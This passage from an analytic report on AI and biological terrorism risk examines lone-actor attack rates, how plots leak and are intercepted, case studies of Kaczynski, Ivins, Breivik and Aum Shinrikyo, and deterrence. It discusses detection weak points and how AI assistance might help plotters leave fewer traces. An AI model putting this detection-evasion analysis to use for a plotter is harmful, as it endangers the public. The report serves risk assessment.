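Both sides rely on incomplete records. American state and local police have no duty to report ideologically motivated plots they handle themselves. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the US this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists he interviewed were convinced that the true figure is above ten.

His model fits the recorded cases only if attempts are under-reported on something like this scale. The three groups' attempt rates add up to about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in 30 years, compared with 13 recorded cases of anyone pursuing a biological agent. Under-reporting could be that high, but the ricin comparison comes from interviews, and ricin is far easier to make than a virus.

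Many hidden attempts would weaken the argument from idle expertise. A successful epidemic attack would be hard to miss, so nearly all hidden attempts must be failures. The more there are, the more people have the motive and the lower each person's chance of success, and help from AI does the most damage under those conditions.

Estimates that use a constant rate of attempts leave out imitation. Jihadist attacks in the West went from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and people with no link to a group carried out half of them. Some studies find that news coverage of mass shootings leads to more of them. One publicised biological attack might likewise lead to others, which an average over quiet decades would not predict. Publicity about disease alone does not seem to have this effect, since Covid-19 apparently did not make al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in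 biological weapons.

Multiplying the share of people who are able by the share who are willing assumes that the two are unrelated. The usual counterexample is Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US government laboratory who the FBI concluded had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Partly because of him, Righetti gives biologists ten times the attempt rate of STEM graduates. One attack in 25 years among 150,000 biologists is about 0.27 per million a year, close to the 0.3 in the model. But this is a single case, and anthrax does not normally spread between people.

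The implications for AI depend on what causes the link. Righetti suggests that biologists are more likely to think of a biological attack and to expect it to work. AI could have the same effect on a beginner. But the motive usually suggested for Ivins was to keep his anthrax vaccine programme alive, and access to a chatbot would not create a motive like that. If insiders' motives mostly come from their jobs, their attempt rate is a poor guide to that of the millions of people whom AI might make capable.

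### What is known about attackers' minds

Psychologists who study attackers often start from fixation, a preoccupation with a person or cause that crowds out the rest of life. Fixation can grow out of an obsession or a delusion, both of which doctors can treat. Among terrorists, it most often grows out of a belief they share with others in their group and hold more and more intensely, in simple and absolute terms. Very few of the many people who share such a belief become fixated on it, so the number of believers is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

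Thomas Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in 2024, had no clear political motive, and Righetti suspects that many lone attackers first want to do something terrible and then look for an ideology to fit. Righetti's estimate, which is based on people's beliefs, would leave these attackers out.

Isolation may remove a restraint, since someone with no allies has no allies to avoid harming. Some research also finds that the most independent lone actors plan for longer and seek more destructive weapons. But many lone attackers are incompetent and make basic mistakes. Paul Gill and colleagues found no uniform profile among the lone-actor terrorists in their 2014 data, which Righetti uses to estimate persistence. Many of the attackers were socially isolated, but not all.

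Even a trait strongly associated with mass killing would not identify the next attacker. In a hypothetical country of 50 million adults, five people attempt a mass killing each year. Half of the attackers are isolated, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Isolated people are then about ten times as likely as the average adult to attack, but only two or three out of 2.5 million attack each year. If every adult took a test that was right for 99 per cent of attackers and 99 per cent of everyone else, it would still flag about half a million harmless people.

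The research is also about people who acted, mostly with guns and explosives, so it can't show how many equally aggrieved and lonely people did nothing because they lacked the means. That is the number that would matter most if AI supplied those means.

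## How are lone plotters found, and how often before they act?

The expected harm from a plot depends on the chance that somebody stops it. In a dataset covering 30 European countries, 26 of 98 plots by lone actors did not lead to an attack, and nearly half of the plotters had given somebody a warning sign. These figures only partly support the view, common among police forces, that lone actors are especially hard to stop because they have no organisation to infiltrate and no accomplices to call.

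### The main datasets

Most of the evidence comes from press reports, court documents and biographies. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor attacks, and recorded what others knew about them beforehand. Other people knew about the plotter's extremist ideology in 79 per cent of cases, family or friends knew that he intended to commit terrorism in 64 per cent, and somebody knew specifics of his preparation in 58 per cent, as summarised in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021).

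Hamm and Spaaij (2015), in *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, looked for every known American case from 1940 to 2013 and found 98. They set aside 15 police stings, because each involved an undercover agent or informant, and compared 38 attackers from before September 2001 with 45 from after. Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism*, built the European dataset of 120 people from 2000 to 2014. Their definition of a lone actor includes pairs and trios.

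Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied fewer people in more detail. They took the 43 best-documented cases from the 2014 dataset, added 12 others, and coded 198 variables for each person. They also had police files for five Dutch cases. The FBI's 2019 study, which the US Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* page summarises, covers 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019) lists its key findings: 83 per cent of the attackers had earlier behaved in a hostile or aggressive way, and 96 per cent had produced writing or videos for others to see. Somebody else knew about the research, planning or preparation in only 25 per cent of cases.

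The table shows the share of plotters who let other people know each kind of thing.

| Dataset | Views or other signs | Intention to attack | Plans or preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gill and colleagues, 119 people | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| Hamm and Spaaij, 83 people | – | 84% before September 2001, 76% after | – |
| Ellis and colleagues, 120 people | 46% | about 30% | about 10% |
| Schuurman and colleagues, 55 people | 86% | about 33% | 26% |
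| FBI study of 52 attacks, from WaterISAC | 96% | – | 25% |

### Why the leakage figures differ

Leakage is a plotter's disclosure of intent or plans before the act. Righetti quotes three estimates of how common it is: 21, 26 and 76 per cent. They differ mainly because researchers define leakage differently. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* gives two definitions from the literature. The older one includes any clue to feelings, fantasies or attitudes that may signal violence, and the later one includes only telling a third party about an intent to harm a target.

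The 76 per cent figure comes from Hamm and Spaaij, who counted any statement that an attack was coming, even if it only implied this, and whether it was made on television, in a letter to a newspaper or in a text message sent hours before the attack. The 26 per cent figure comes from Schuurman and colleagues and covers only people who revealed something specific, such as a plan to kill a particular person.

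Ellis and colleagues report that leakage revealed only an extremist ideology in 35 per cent of cases, an intention to act in 44 per cent and details of the attack in 21 per cent. These figures add up to 100 per cent, although only 46 per cent of the plotters leaked anything, so they must be shares of the leakers. That means about 10 per cent of all plotters gave away details. Righetti treats the 21 per cent as a share of all lone actors and uses it to set an upper limit of about 80 per cent on operational success. The corrected figure would raise that limit to about 90 per cent.

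Schuurman and colleagues found that 26 per cent of their sample disclosed their plans, compared with 58 per cent in the 2014 study, even though most of their cases come from the 2014 dataset. The gap is due more to how the studies defined disclosure than to who was in the samples. Schuurman and colleagues also report that 58 per cent of their sample gave others the idea that they were doing something suspicious and potentially violent, which may be closer to what the 2014 study counted.

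The FBI researchers asked nearly the same question as Gill and colleagues, whether anyone knew about the preparation, but got 25 per cent instead of 58. One reason is that the FBI researchers studied only attacks that went ahead, so their sample excludes plotters who were reported and stopped in time. This can't be the whole explanation, though. If 58 of 100 plotters had let somebody know about their preparation, the police would have to stop 44 of those 58 and none of the other 42 for the share among attackers to fall to 25 per cent. No dataset suggests that the police stop that many, and the two teams probably differed in what they counted as knowing.

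### From a warning to an arrest

A disclosure stops a plot only if the person who hears it takes it seriously and tells someone in time. Gill (2024), in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet*, reports that no further action followed in about 38 per cent of cases, and that in nearly 10 per cent the plotter received aid. About a third of disclosures happen in the last week before the attack. Ellis and Pantucci (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, cite research showing that the people closest to a potential extremist are often reluctant to intervene.

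From these figures, we can roughly estimate how many plots such warnings could stop. Suppose the figures apply to the same population, everyone who neither ignores the plotter nor helps him goes to the police, and a warning in the last week comes too late. If 26 per cent of plotters disclose specific plans, the share stopped is 0.26 × 0.53 × 0.68, or about 9 per cent. If 58 per cent let somebody know about their preparation, it is about 21 per cent. The police will not act on every report, which would lower both estimates, but a plotter who tells several people is more likely to be reported, which would raise them.

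Hamm and Spaaij describe a case in which a family's warning reached the police too late. On the morning of 1 November 2013, Paul Ciancia sent his brother a text message that suggested he was about to kill himself. His father rang the local police, who rang the police in Los Angeles. Officers reached Ciancia's flat six minutes after that call, but he had started shooting at Los Angeles airport about 45 minutes earlier.

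Even repeated warnings to the authorities may not prevent an attack. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* reports that the young man who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024 had been referred three times to government programmes for preventing extremism. Of the lone actors whom Schuurman and colleagues studied, 49 per cent had some contact with the authorities while planning or preparing, often over unrelated crimes, and 27 per cent were already suspected of involvement in terrorism. But many more people make threats than carry them out, and the police can't watch them all for months.

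Attackers without a political cause may also be less likely to leak their intentions. The National Institute of Justice reports that lone-actor terrorists were significantly more likely than mass murderers to tell friends, family or a wider audience that they intended violence. Someone whose only aim is to kill as many people as possible might be more like the mass murderers.

### What starts an investigation

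Schuurman and colleagues cite a study by Strom and others, which found that law enforcement or members of the public first discovered over 80 per cent of foiled attacks on American targets between 1999 and 2009. That figure includes plots by groups and does not separate discoveries by the public from those by law enforcement.

Ellis and colleagues examine how lone actors were discovered, excluding those whom the police identified during or just after an attack. Intelligence work led to 88 per cent of the interventions against religiously inspired plotters, whereas chance played a part in the discovery of 40 per cent of right-wing ones. Both percentages rest on few cases, since only 9 religiously inspired and 14 right-wing plots stopped short of an attack. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the intelligence services were more attuned to religious extremism.

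Chance discoveries usually came from routine work by people who were not looking for a terrorist. One man injured himself testing a device, and his injuries raised suspicion after a helicopter took him to hospital. Police discovered another man's bomb-making while searching his home for indecent images of children. They uncovered a third plot after arresting a man for urinating on a railway platform, and identified a fourth plotter after a traffic stop. In another case, relatives came across receipts for chemicals.

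Carelessness makes such discoveries more likely. Schuurman and colleagues found that only 26 per cent of their sample took any measures to keep the plot secret, 24 per cent tried to hide weapons or components and 6 per cent protected their data. Most kept everything at home. The researchers worry most about careful plotters, such as Ted Kaczynski, because they are among the most dangerous and may be the hardest to find.

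The European data also suggest that competent plotters are less likely to be intercepted. The authorities prevented 18 per cent of the attacks planned by people with military training or experience, and 36 per cent of those planned by people without it. Ellis and colleagues can't establish the cause, but the pattern fits Righetti's assumption that people able to build a virus would also be better than average at the practical side of a plot.

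The choice of weapon makes a larger difference. All the identified firearms plots and 92 per cent of plots with knives or similar weapons led to an attack, but only 45 per cent of explosives plots did. Someone who builds a bomb has to buy materials, experiment and wait, so others have more to notice and more can go wrong. A plot to build a virus resembles a bomb plot in this respect, though the materials attract less suspicion.

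### What accomplices give away

Many plotters give themselves away when they look for help. Rose and Morrison read the court records of 31 Americans inspired by Islamic State who were convicted for acts or plots between 2014 and 2019. Those convicted tended to express general support for violence publicly, in writing online, but more often disclosed their intentions and specific plans aloud, offline, to people they took for fellow sympathisers. Such a listener may be an informant or an undercover agent. Hamm and Spaaij set aside 15 stings, a quarter of their American cases after September 2001.

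*Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compares lone actors with groups, using data from federal prosecutions on 264 completed or prevented incidents since 1980. On average, group members were arrested 370 days after their first preparatory act, and lone actors more than 1,900 days after theirs. Righetti, citing the same research, reports that 80 per cent of lone actors remained free for more than a year, compared with 50 per cent of groups, which suggests that the difference in averages is not due only to a few people who hid for many years.

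Smith and colleagues found no difference between lone actors and groups in how long they planned, so much of the gap must fall after a first attack, when a lone actor has no accomplice who might talk and stays free to strike again. The 1,900 days are therefore not five years of undetected planning, and the gap is better evidence about r, the chance of arrest after an act, than about interception. The data also leave out attackers who died before being charged and those who were never caught.

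The number of preparatory acts is more directly relevant to interception. Smith and colleagues count 8.4 recorded acts per incident for groups and 2.5 for lone actors. Many of the groups' acts were meetings, which the police could infiltrate. If each act had an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting the police, a group would face a 35 per cent chance of interception and a lone actor 12 per cent. The real difference may be smaller, because investigators can learn about more of a group's acts when its members testify against each other.

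An AI model that replaced accomplices could therefore make some plots harder to detect, depending on what the accomplices did. A model can explain a technique or correct a mistake, so a plotter might avoid asking someone who turns out to be an informant, but it usually can't take delivery of materials or provide a place to work. In Schuurman and colleagues' sample, only 16 per cent had help with planning and 29 per cent with preparation, so most ordinary lone attackers had few helpers to replace. The effect could be much greater for a plot that now requires a team with several kinds of expertise.

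Plotters who use AI would still have some reasons to talk to other people. Of the same 55 people, 62 per cent had contact with radicals or extremists, often in groups that encouraged violence, and many wanted recognition. Someone who gets all his technical advice from a chatbot may still boast to a friend, and the chatbot's operator may keep a record of his chats.

The shift away from groups started before modern chatbots. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) covers 143 attackers sentenced between 1983 and 2021. Police Professional's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* reports that lone-actor attacks became more prominent over time.

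### Supplies and premises

A plotter who needs special materials has to deal with sellers, who can refuse a suspicious order or report it. A refusal may only delay the plot, while a report also gives the police a name.

Governments control the sale of some chemicals that can be used to make bombs. Hamm and Spaaij count 234 people killed or injured by lone bombers in the United States from 1940 to 2000, but only six from 2001 to 2013. They suggest that the strict controls on bomb-making materials after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing may explain the decline. The evidence for this is weak, because the earlier period includes several years when the controls were in force and a few people who bombed repeatedly. Hamm and Spaaij also found that lone attackers came to prefer guns, so the controls may have changed the method more than the number of attempts.

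Many companies that make DNA to order screen their orders. They generally check whether the requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. When Righetti wrote in 2025, government guidelines on screening were not legally binding and practice varied a lot. He had asked experts what share of STEM graduates could obtain the DNA for a dangerous influenza virus if screening remained voluntary. The median answer was 10 per cent, but a large group gave far higher figures, some of them citing private tests of the screening.

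Buying ordinary laboratory equipment is a weaker sign of a plot, because so many people buy it for legal reasons. Buying a gun is also a weaker sign than making explosives. Schuurman and colleagues found that 71 per cent of explosives were made specifically to do violence, but only 47 per cent of firearms were bought for the attack.

Premises can also attract attention, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the work done there. Officials discovered an illegal biological laboratory in Reedley, California, because of a building violation, without having known that it was a laboratory. Righetti, who cites the case, does not present it as part of a terrorist plot. The case shows that a laboratory can escape the checks meant for it and still be found, but not how many others remain hidden.

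### Attempts to obtain unconventional weapons

The closest thing to a record of biological plots is a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Righetti counts 581 attempts in it, of which 263 (45 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was 26 per cent for individuals (21 of 82), 20 per cent for biological agents (26 of 130) and 21 per cent for individuals seeking biological agents (10 of 48). Because there are only 48 cases in the last group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is wide, from about 12 to 34 per cent.

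Righetti does not say how the other 38 attempts failed, so we can't conclude that the police stop four out of five such plots. Some plotters could have given up or bungled the work without the police ever hearing of them. The ten who succeeded did not necessarily go on to hurt anyone.

He expects the database to overstate success, because successful acquisitions are easier to observe than failed attempts. But some of the plotters needed closely monitored substances, and general biological equipment may be easier to get.

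### How many plots the police stop

The 26 European plots that stopped short of an attack are 27 per cent of the total. Similarly, Schuurman and colleagues report that 26 per cent of their sample were arrested at an advanced stage of planning and preparation. The FBI study can't provide a comparable figure because it includes only completed attacks.

The European figure could be too low or too high. Ellis and colleagues note that the public record omits some plots that people abandoned or the authorities disrupted early. If the police had stopped another 50 plots that went unrecorded, the interception rate would be 76 out of 148, or 51 per cent. But some of the 26 intercepted plots might never have become attacks, because the plotter might have lost interest or, in a sting, failed without the undercover agent's help. If half of them would have come to nothing, the police stopped 13 out of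 85 serious plots, or 15 per cent.

Both calculations leave the number of attacks at 72, so an analyst who starts from past attacks can ignore the difference as long as policing and plotters stay the same. The difference matters once AI changes the chance of interception. Suppose a new tool lets plotters carry out half of the attacks that police now stop. Attacks rise by 9 per cent if the true interception rate is 15 per cent, but by 53 per cent if it is 51 per cent, because police were stopping many more attacks than the public record shows.

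## What gave away attackers who stayed hidden for months or years?

The datasets on lone actors count how many plotters revealed clues, but they can't show what happened to those clues afterwards. A clue may sit unread in an official's files for months, or in a relative's house for decades. Investigators and researchers have reconstructed the histories of Ted Kaczynski, Bruce Ivins, Anders Breivik and the cult Aum Shinrikyo in enough detail to show this.

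These four cases are a poor guide to how often plotters stay hidden. All of them ended in deaths, so they leave out everyone the police stopped in time, and they also leave out attackers who were never identified. Long concealment also makes people famous. If a thousand people each set out to send sixteen bombs, and the police had a 30 per cent chance of catching each of them after every bomb, about three would still be free after the sixteenth, and those three would be the ones people wrote books about. Kaczynski sent sixteen bombs, but we can infer little from that alone about the usual chance of arrest.

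### Ted Kaczynski

Kaczynski's first bomb injured a security guard at Northwestern University on 25 May 1978. Over the next 17 years, his bombs killed three people and injured nearly two dozen more, according to TIME's *The Unabomber* (2013). He had lived in isolation in Montana since the early 1970s, according to EBSCO's *Unabomber capture*, so he had no accomplice or housemate who might talk. The investigation was among the most expensive in FBI history, but ABA Journal's *April 3, 1996* reports that it produced few solid leads. The FBI says investigators weren't certain the bomber was a man and looked into several women.

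In a journal entry that prosecutors later filed in court, Kaczynski wrote that if he succeeded in killing people he might be caught, "not alive, I fervently hope!" He also expected others to portray him as a "sickie", according to the Associated Press' *Kaczynski Wrote of Plans to Kill, U.S. Says* (1997). A government psychiatrist picked the entry to show that he was sane, so it may not be typical of the journal. But it fits what he did after his arrest, when he tried to dismiss his lawyers to defend himself on political grounds. He then pleaded guilty to avoid the death penalty, which is surprising given the journal.

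Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was exposed by his wish for a serious hearing. In 1995 he sent out a 35,000-word essay on the evils of modern technology and offered to stop his attacks if newspapers printed it. After much debate about giving in to a terrorist, the head of the FBI and the attorney general approved publication because they hoped a reader would recognise the author.

Linda Patrik, who was married to Ted Kaczynski's brother David, noticed that the Unabomber manifesto resembled letters David had received from Ted. David expected to read a page and prove her wrong, but he thought it sounded like his brother. The couple consulted a private investigator and a former FBI expert on behaviour before they approached the authorities, according to A&E's *Thirty Years Ago, Unabomber Ted Kaczynski Published the Manifesto*. Smithsonian Magazine describes months of anguish. David's lawyer contacted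 the FBI in January 1996, and agents arrested Ted on 3 April.

David also gave the FBI a 23-page essay Ted had written in 1971, seven years before the first bomb. It made many of the same complaints as the manifesto, and both used the phrase "sphere of human freedom." Until the manifesto was published, the essay was useless as evidence, because the family had no reason to compare it with anything and the FBI didn't know it existed.

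It also prompted thousands of people to suggest suspects to the FBI, and a great many of those suggestions were wrong. David's stood out because he could supply biographical details as well as a resemblance. His brother had taught at Berkeley, where two of the bombs had been placed, and had later lived in Salt Lake City. The studies of leakage mostly measure whether a plotter revealed an intention or a plan. David instead recognised a set of beliefs and a way of writing, which he could do only because he had known the writer for decades.

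### Bruce Ivins

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the government's case that Ivins, who worked at the US Army's infectious disease research institute, sent them alone. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so the case was never tested in court.

Investigators learned little from the letters themselves. They found no fingerprints on the envelopes, and the fibres they collected matched nothing. A trace of human DNA came from an FBI laboratory technician. Investigators also compared marks on the photocopied letters with 1,014 sets of copies from machines in or near every laboratory known to hold the same strain of anthrax, and found no match. They needed nearly a year and swabs from 621 letterboxes to establish where the sender had posted the letters.

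Meanwhile, suspicious behaviour led investigators to the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute. Eight people gave the FBI his name in the first four months. He had boasted of knowing how to turn anthrax into a weapon, had given presentations about anthrax letters, and had filled prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats the disease. But people in biodefence often used such scenarios for training, and he was taking the antibiotic for a persistent infection. By August 2002 the public knew the FBI was interested in him. Investigators finally excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held what they took to be the source of the anthrax.

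They could make that argument because few people could have obtained the material. All the letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from nature only once, from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The investigators found 15 American and three foreign laboratories that held it, and compiled access records for each. They would have had a longer list of suspects if the attacker had used common goods bought in a shop.

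### What the genetics could and could not show

Every laboratory sample of the Ames strain descends from that one cow, so investigators could not identify the laboratory from the strain alone. They used small mutations to tell samples apart. This is a method from microbial forensics, which uses a microbe's genetic and physical features to work out where it came from.

When scientists grew bacteria from the letters on plates, some colonies looked different from the rest, and each unusual appearance corresponded to one or more mutations. The scientists developed tests for four of these variants and used them to check a repository of Ames samples that the FBI had collected from laboratories around the world. A sample may share one variant with the letters by chance, but several shared variants suggest a common source. By 2007 the investigators had concluded that the anthrax in the letters descended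 from a single flask, RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and looked after.

The Justice Department calls this finding conclusive, but the scientists whom the FBI asked to review the work were more cautious. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask but did not demonstrate it. Some of the mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the investigation had not rigorously explored. The instructions to laboratories for preparing samples were too loose to ensure that the samples were comparable, which weakens any inference from a match or the lack of one. The flask also could not have been the immediate source, because someone must have grown the bacteria again at least once before mailing them.

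The council took no view on whether Ivins was guilty and did not review the rest of the police work. It did not contradict the FBI's overall conclusion (Associated Press, 2011).

Ordinary evidence links Ivins to the flask's contents. Laboratory records show that he was alone there late at night and at weekends just before each mailing, which he had not done before and did not do again. Printing flaws on the envelopes pointed to a batch sold at post offices in Maryland and Virginia, including one near his home. The Justice Department also reports that it investigated and ruled out everyone else with access to the flask or to material he had sent to two other laboratories.

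The case against Ivins has two parts, and their probabilities have to be multiplied. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an 80 per cent chance the flask was the source and, if it was, a 90 per cent chance that Ivins was the sender. The probability that he was the sender is then 72 per cent, plus any chance that he was the sender but used another source. A doubt about the genetics therefore weakens the inference from the night shifts. The council found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill the sender had needed, which also makes the night shifts harder to interpret.

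The records of those nights existed from the start, but Ivins was one of hundreds of people who met at least one of the investigators' criteria. The records became important only after the flask had shortened the list. Health professionals also knew of warning signs. A therapist later stated in court papers that Ivins had a history of homicidal threats going back to his student days.

Ivins feared for his vaccine programme before the attacks, according to the Justice Department, and seems to have feared discovery after them. He sent himself an e-mail to find out whether investigators were reading his messages, and listed 12 reasons for suspecting two former colleagues. After agents searched his home in November 2007, he threw away a book about codes and went out at one in the morning to check that the rubbish lorry had taken it. He took an overdose the following July, while prosecutors were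 preparing charges. An innocent man under surveillance might also behave oddly, and Hatfill's case is a reason not to put much weight on odd behaviour alone.

### Anders Breivik

Breivik killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011 by bombing the government offices in Oslo and then shooting people at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. While preparing, he wrote about his fear of discovery and used a business as cover, but the security service received his name more than seven months before the attacks.

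Breivik's name reached Norway's Police Security Service (PST) through Global Shield, a customs project in which more than 70 countries watched trade in chemicals that can be used in explosives. On 3 December 2010, Norwegian customs e-mailed PST about a man who had imported one of these chemicals. A customs official had also searched the register of foreign payments on his own initiative, and he attached a list of 41 other people, including Breivik, who had paid the same foreign supplier.

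PST's *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), the service's review of its own work, says that an official looked up the importer the same day and found nothing, but that nobody looked up the 41. PST had no guidelines for handling information from the project, and its sections did not settle who was responsible for it until late April. On 5 May 2011, 78 days before the attacks, an official closed the matter without further action.

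PST reconstructed what its staff would have found if they had searched for the 41 people, and concluded that a check would not have led to further inquiries about Breivik. Police registers contained something on 22 of them. Breivik's entries were a fine for graffiti, a conviction for drunk driving on a moped, a dropped financial case and his gun permits. Several others looked more worrying, including people with recorded links to explosives and a man convicted of violence. Unlike most of the others, Breivik was active on political websites, but PST did not think his posts there stood out.

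PST had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the reconstruction is detailed enough to be fairly convincing as an account of a routine check. A less routine check could have found more. After the attacks, PST contacted 139 people connected with suppliers Breivik had dealt with. Twelve caused concern, and two received special attention. The police arrested one of the two, and both had already been on the customs list.

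PST could not know that any of the 41 people on the list was dangerous, since all they had in common was a payment to a company that sold goods legally. In hindsight, a list of 41 names that includes a future mass killer is a very good lead, because Norway has millions of adults.

The 22 July Commission (2012), the official inquiry, saw more room for improvement than PST did. It concluded that with better working methods and a broader focus, PST could have become aware of Breivik before the attacks. But it found no grounds for saying that PST "could and should have averted the attacks". Even if PST had been aware of him, it would still have needed enough evidence to act.

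The commission traced the failure partly to how warnings moved between agencies. The customs message included concerns from the postal service and the civil protection directorate, but PST did not connect them. The law also set inconsistent thresholds. A customs officer needed stronger suspicion to tell PST about disturbing items in someone's luggage than PST needed to plant listening devices. PST's survey of its staff found that some thought the threshold for recording a name was higher than it was and worried about being criticized for recording too much. The bodies that supervised PST looked for excessive recording, but nobody checked whether it was recording too little.

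Breivik stayed hidden until he attacked. The commission nevertheless concluded that Norway could have prevented the bombing without knowing anything about him. In 2004 the government had decided to protect its offices against attack, but seven years later someone could still park a car bomb near the entrance, which a street barrier could have prevented.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Groups usually give the police more chances to discover a plot than lone actors do, and Aum Shinrikyo was a very large group. The 1996 journal article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its membership at about 50,000, including some 10,000 in Japan, and its assets at more than a billion dollars.

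Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons from 1990 but did not release sarin on the Tokyo underground until 20 March 1995. The attack eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Between 1990 and the attack, members sprayed biological material several times to try to kill large numbers of people. The cult had also bought more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients, but *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) notes that only a later, intensive police investigation revealed this.

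Aum Shinrikyo's size did not give it away. Members of a closed cult do not decide independently whether to talk, because they share a leader, a faith and a fear of the same punishment. And a warning or a conspicuous purchase leads to an arrest only if the police are willing to follow it up. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) describes a group that worked for years under weak police scrutiny. The study draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Prisoners may slant their accounts, but few other people could describe the failed attacks first-hand.

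Less is known about what the cult's leaders feared, though Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. Like Breivik, the cult lost its secrecy when it carried out an attack too large for the authorities to overlook.

### Would AI have changed the traces?

The last column of the table is conjecture. None of these attackers had a modern AI model, and no evidence shows how they would have used one.

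| Case | Fear | Trace missed at first | What ended the secrecy | AI help (conjecture) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaczynski, 17 years | Capture alive; dismissal as mad | Essay from 1971 | Family recognised his published writing | Might have disguised his style |
| Ivins, over six years | End of his research; later, discovery | Laboratory hours | Genetic comparison, then records | Would have removed little; might have added chats |
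| Breivik, seven months after the tip | Discovery | Name on a customs list | The attack | Might have added a second warning |
| Aum Shinrikyo, about five years | Unclear | Purchases and failed attacks | The attack and the investigation after it | Might have reduced the number of people who knew |

Kaczynski's is the case where AI could most plausibly have removed the evidence that identified the attacker. A chatbot could have reworded his essay, although how well software disguises a writer's style needs to be tested. His brother David recognised the philosophy as well as the prose, and rewording would not have changed the philosophy. Kaczynski might also have refused the help, because he killed people to get his own words read and those words attacked technology.

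Advice from a chatbot would not have changed the ancestry of the bacteria or the record of Ivins's nights in the laboratory. He was already an expert, so he needed advice less than a beginner would. But he wrote a great deal about his state of mind in e-mails, and someone with that habit might have confided in a chatbot too.

Breivik's payment would have appeared in the register no matter who advised him. If he had also discussed his plans with a chatbot, and the company had reported him, PST would have had two weak warnings instead of one. Two lists can be much more informative than either alone. Suppose AI companies had reported 1,000 of Norway's roughly four million adults. If the reports were unrelated to the customs list, the expected overlap with its 41 names would be about 0.01 people, so anyone on both lists would deserve a close look. The real overlap would be larger, because hobbyists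 who buy chemicals also ask questions about them. Someone would also have to compare the lists, and in 2010 nobody at PST looked up the names on the customs list.

With AI, Aum Shinrikyo might have needed fewer specialists, leaving fewer people who could betray it. It would still have needed premises and supplies. The police had not acted on the traces left by this billion-dollar organisation, so leaving slightly fewer would probably have made little difference to Aum. Leaving fewer traces could matter much more to a group that the police were already watching.

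## Does a higher chance of being caught reduce crime?

The cases of four attackers who went ahead despite the risk of capture can't show how many other people that risk deterred. To measure deterrence, researchers need a crime that many people commit and a change in the chance of capture that was not caused by a change in crime. They have found both for burglary, robbery and assault, but much less often for crimes committed online.

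### The economic model

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 paper, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the time in another way. The value they expect from the offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is the gain from the offence (including any pleasure), f is the punishment converted into money, and U is how much the person values each result.

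Suppose a burglar expects to make £1,000 and thinks the likely sentence would be as bad as losing £5,000. If each pound matters equally to him, the formula reduces to Y − pf. With a 10 per cent chance of conviction, the burglary is worth £500 to him, and with a 20 per cent chance it is worth nothing. If he could earn £300 in the same time legally, he would give up burglary once the chance of conviction reached 14 per cent. Better legal pay can therefore prevent crime even if the police change nothing. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) review the economic research in *Criminal Deterrence* and report considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to legal work, and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

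A burglar who cares only about his average loss would be deterred equally by a doubling of the chance of being caught and a doubling of the punishment. Becker knew that people with experience of the courts thought certainty mattered more than severity, and he worked out what that would imply about offenders. A 20 per cent chance of losing £5,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing £10,000 both cost £1,000 on average. A cautious person dislikes the second more because the possible loss is larger. Someone who likes taking risks prefers it because he is more likely to lose nothing. In Becker's model, then, certainty deters more than severity only if offenders like taking risks.

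Other explanations do not assume that offenders like taking risks. The National Institute of Justice points out that criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes, so they may not notice when a penalty rises. Many also seem to care little about the distant future. Suppose someone minds each year in prison half as much as the year before it. Doubling a five-year sentence then makes it only about 3 per cent worse to him, whereas doubling the chance of getting five years makes the threat twice as bad.

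### Sentences and patrols

Of the five studies of imprisonment that Nagin singles out as convincing, three found no deterrent effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on killings. In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably at 18, when offenders move to the harsher adult courts. Young American men in one survey thought the chance of jail for car theft rose by about 5 percentage points when they reached that age, but the survey found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

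The other two studies did find an effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. In an experiment on unpaid fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made many people pay. Nagin concludes that the first part of a sentence can deter crime, but that adding years to an already long sentence deters little more.

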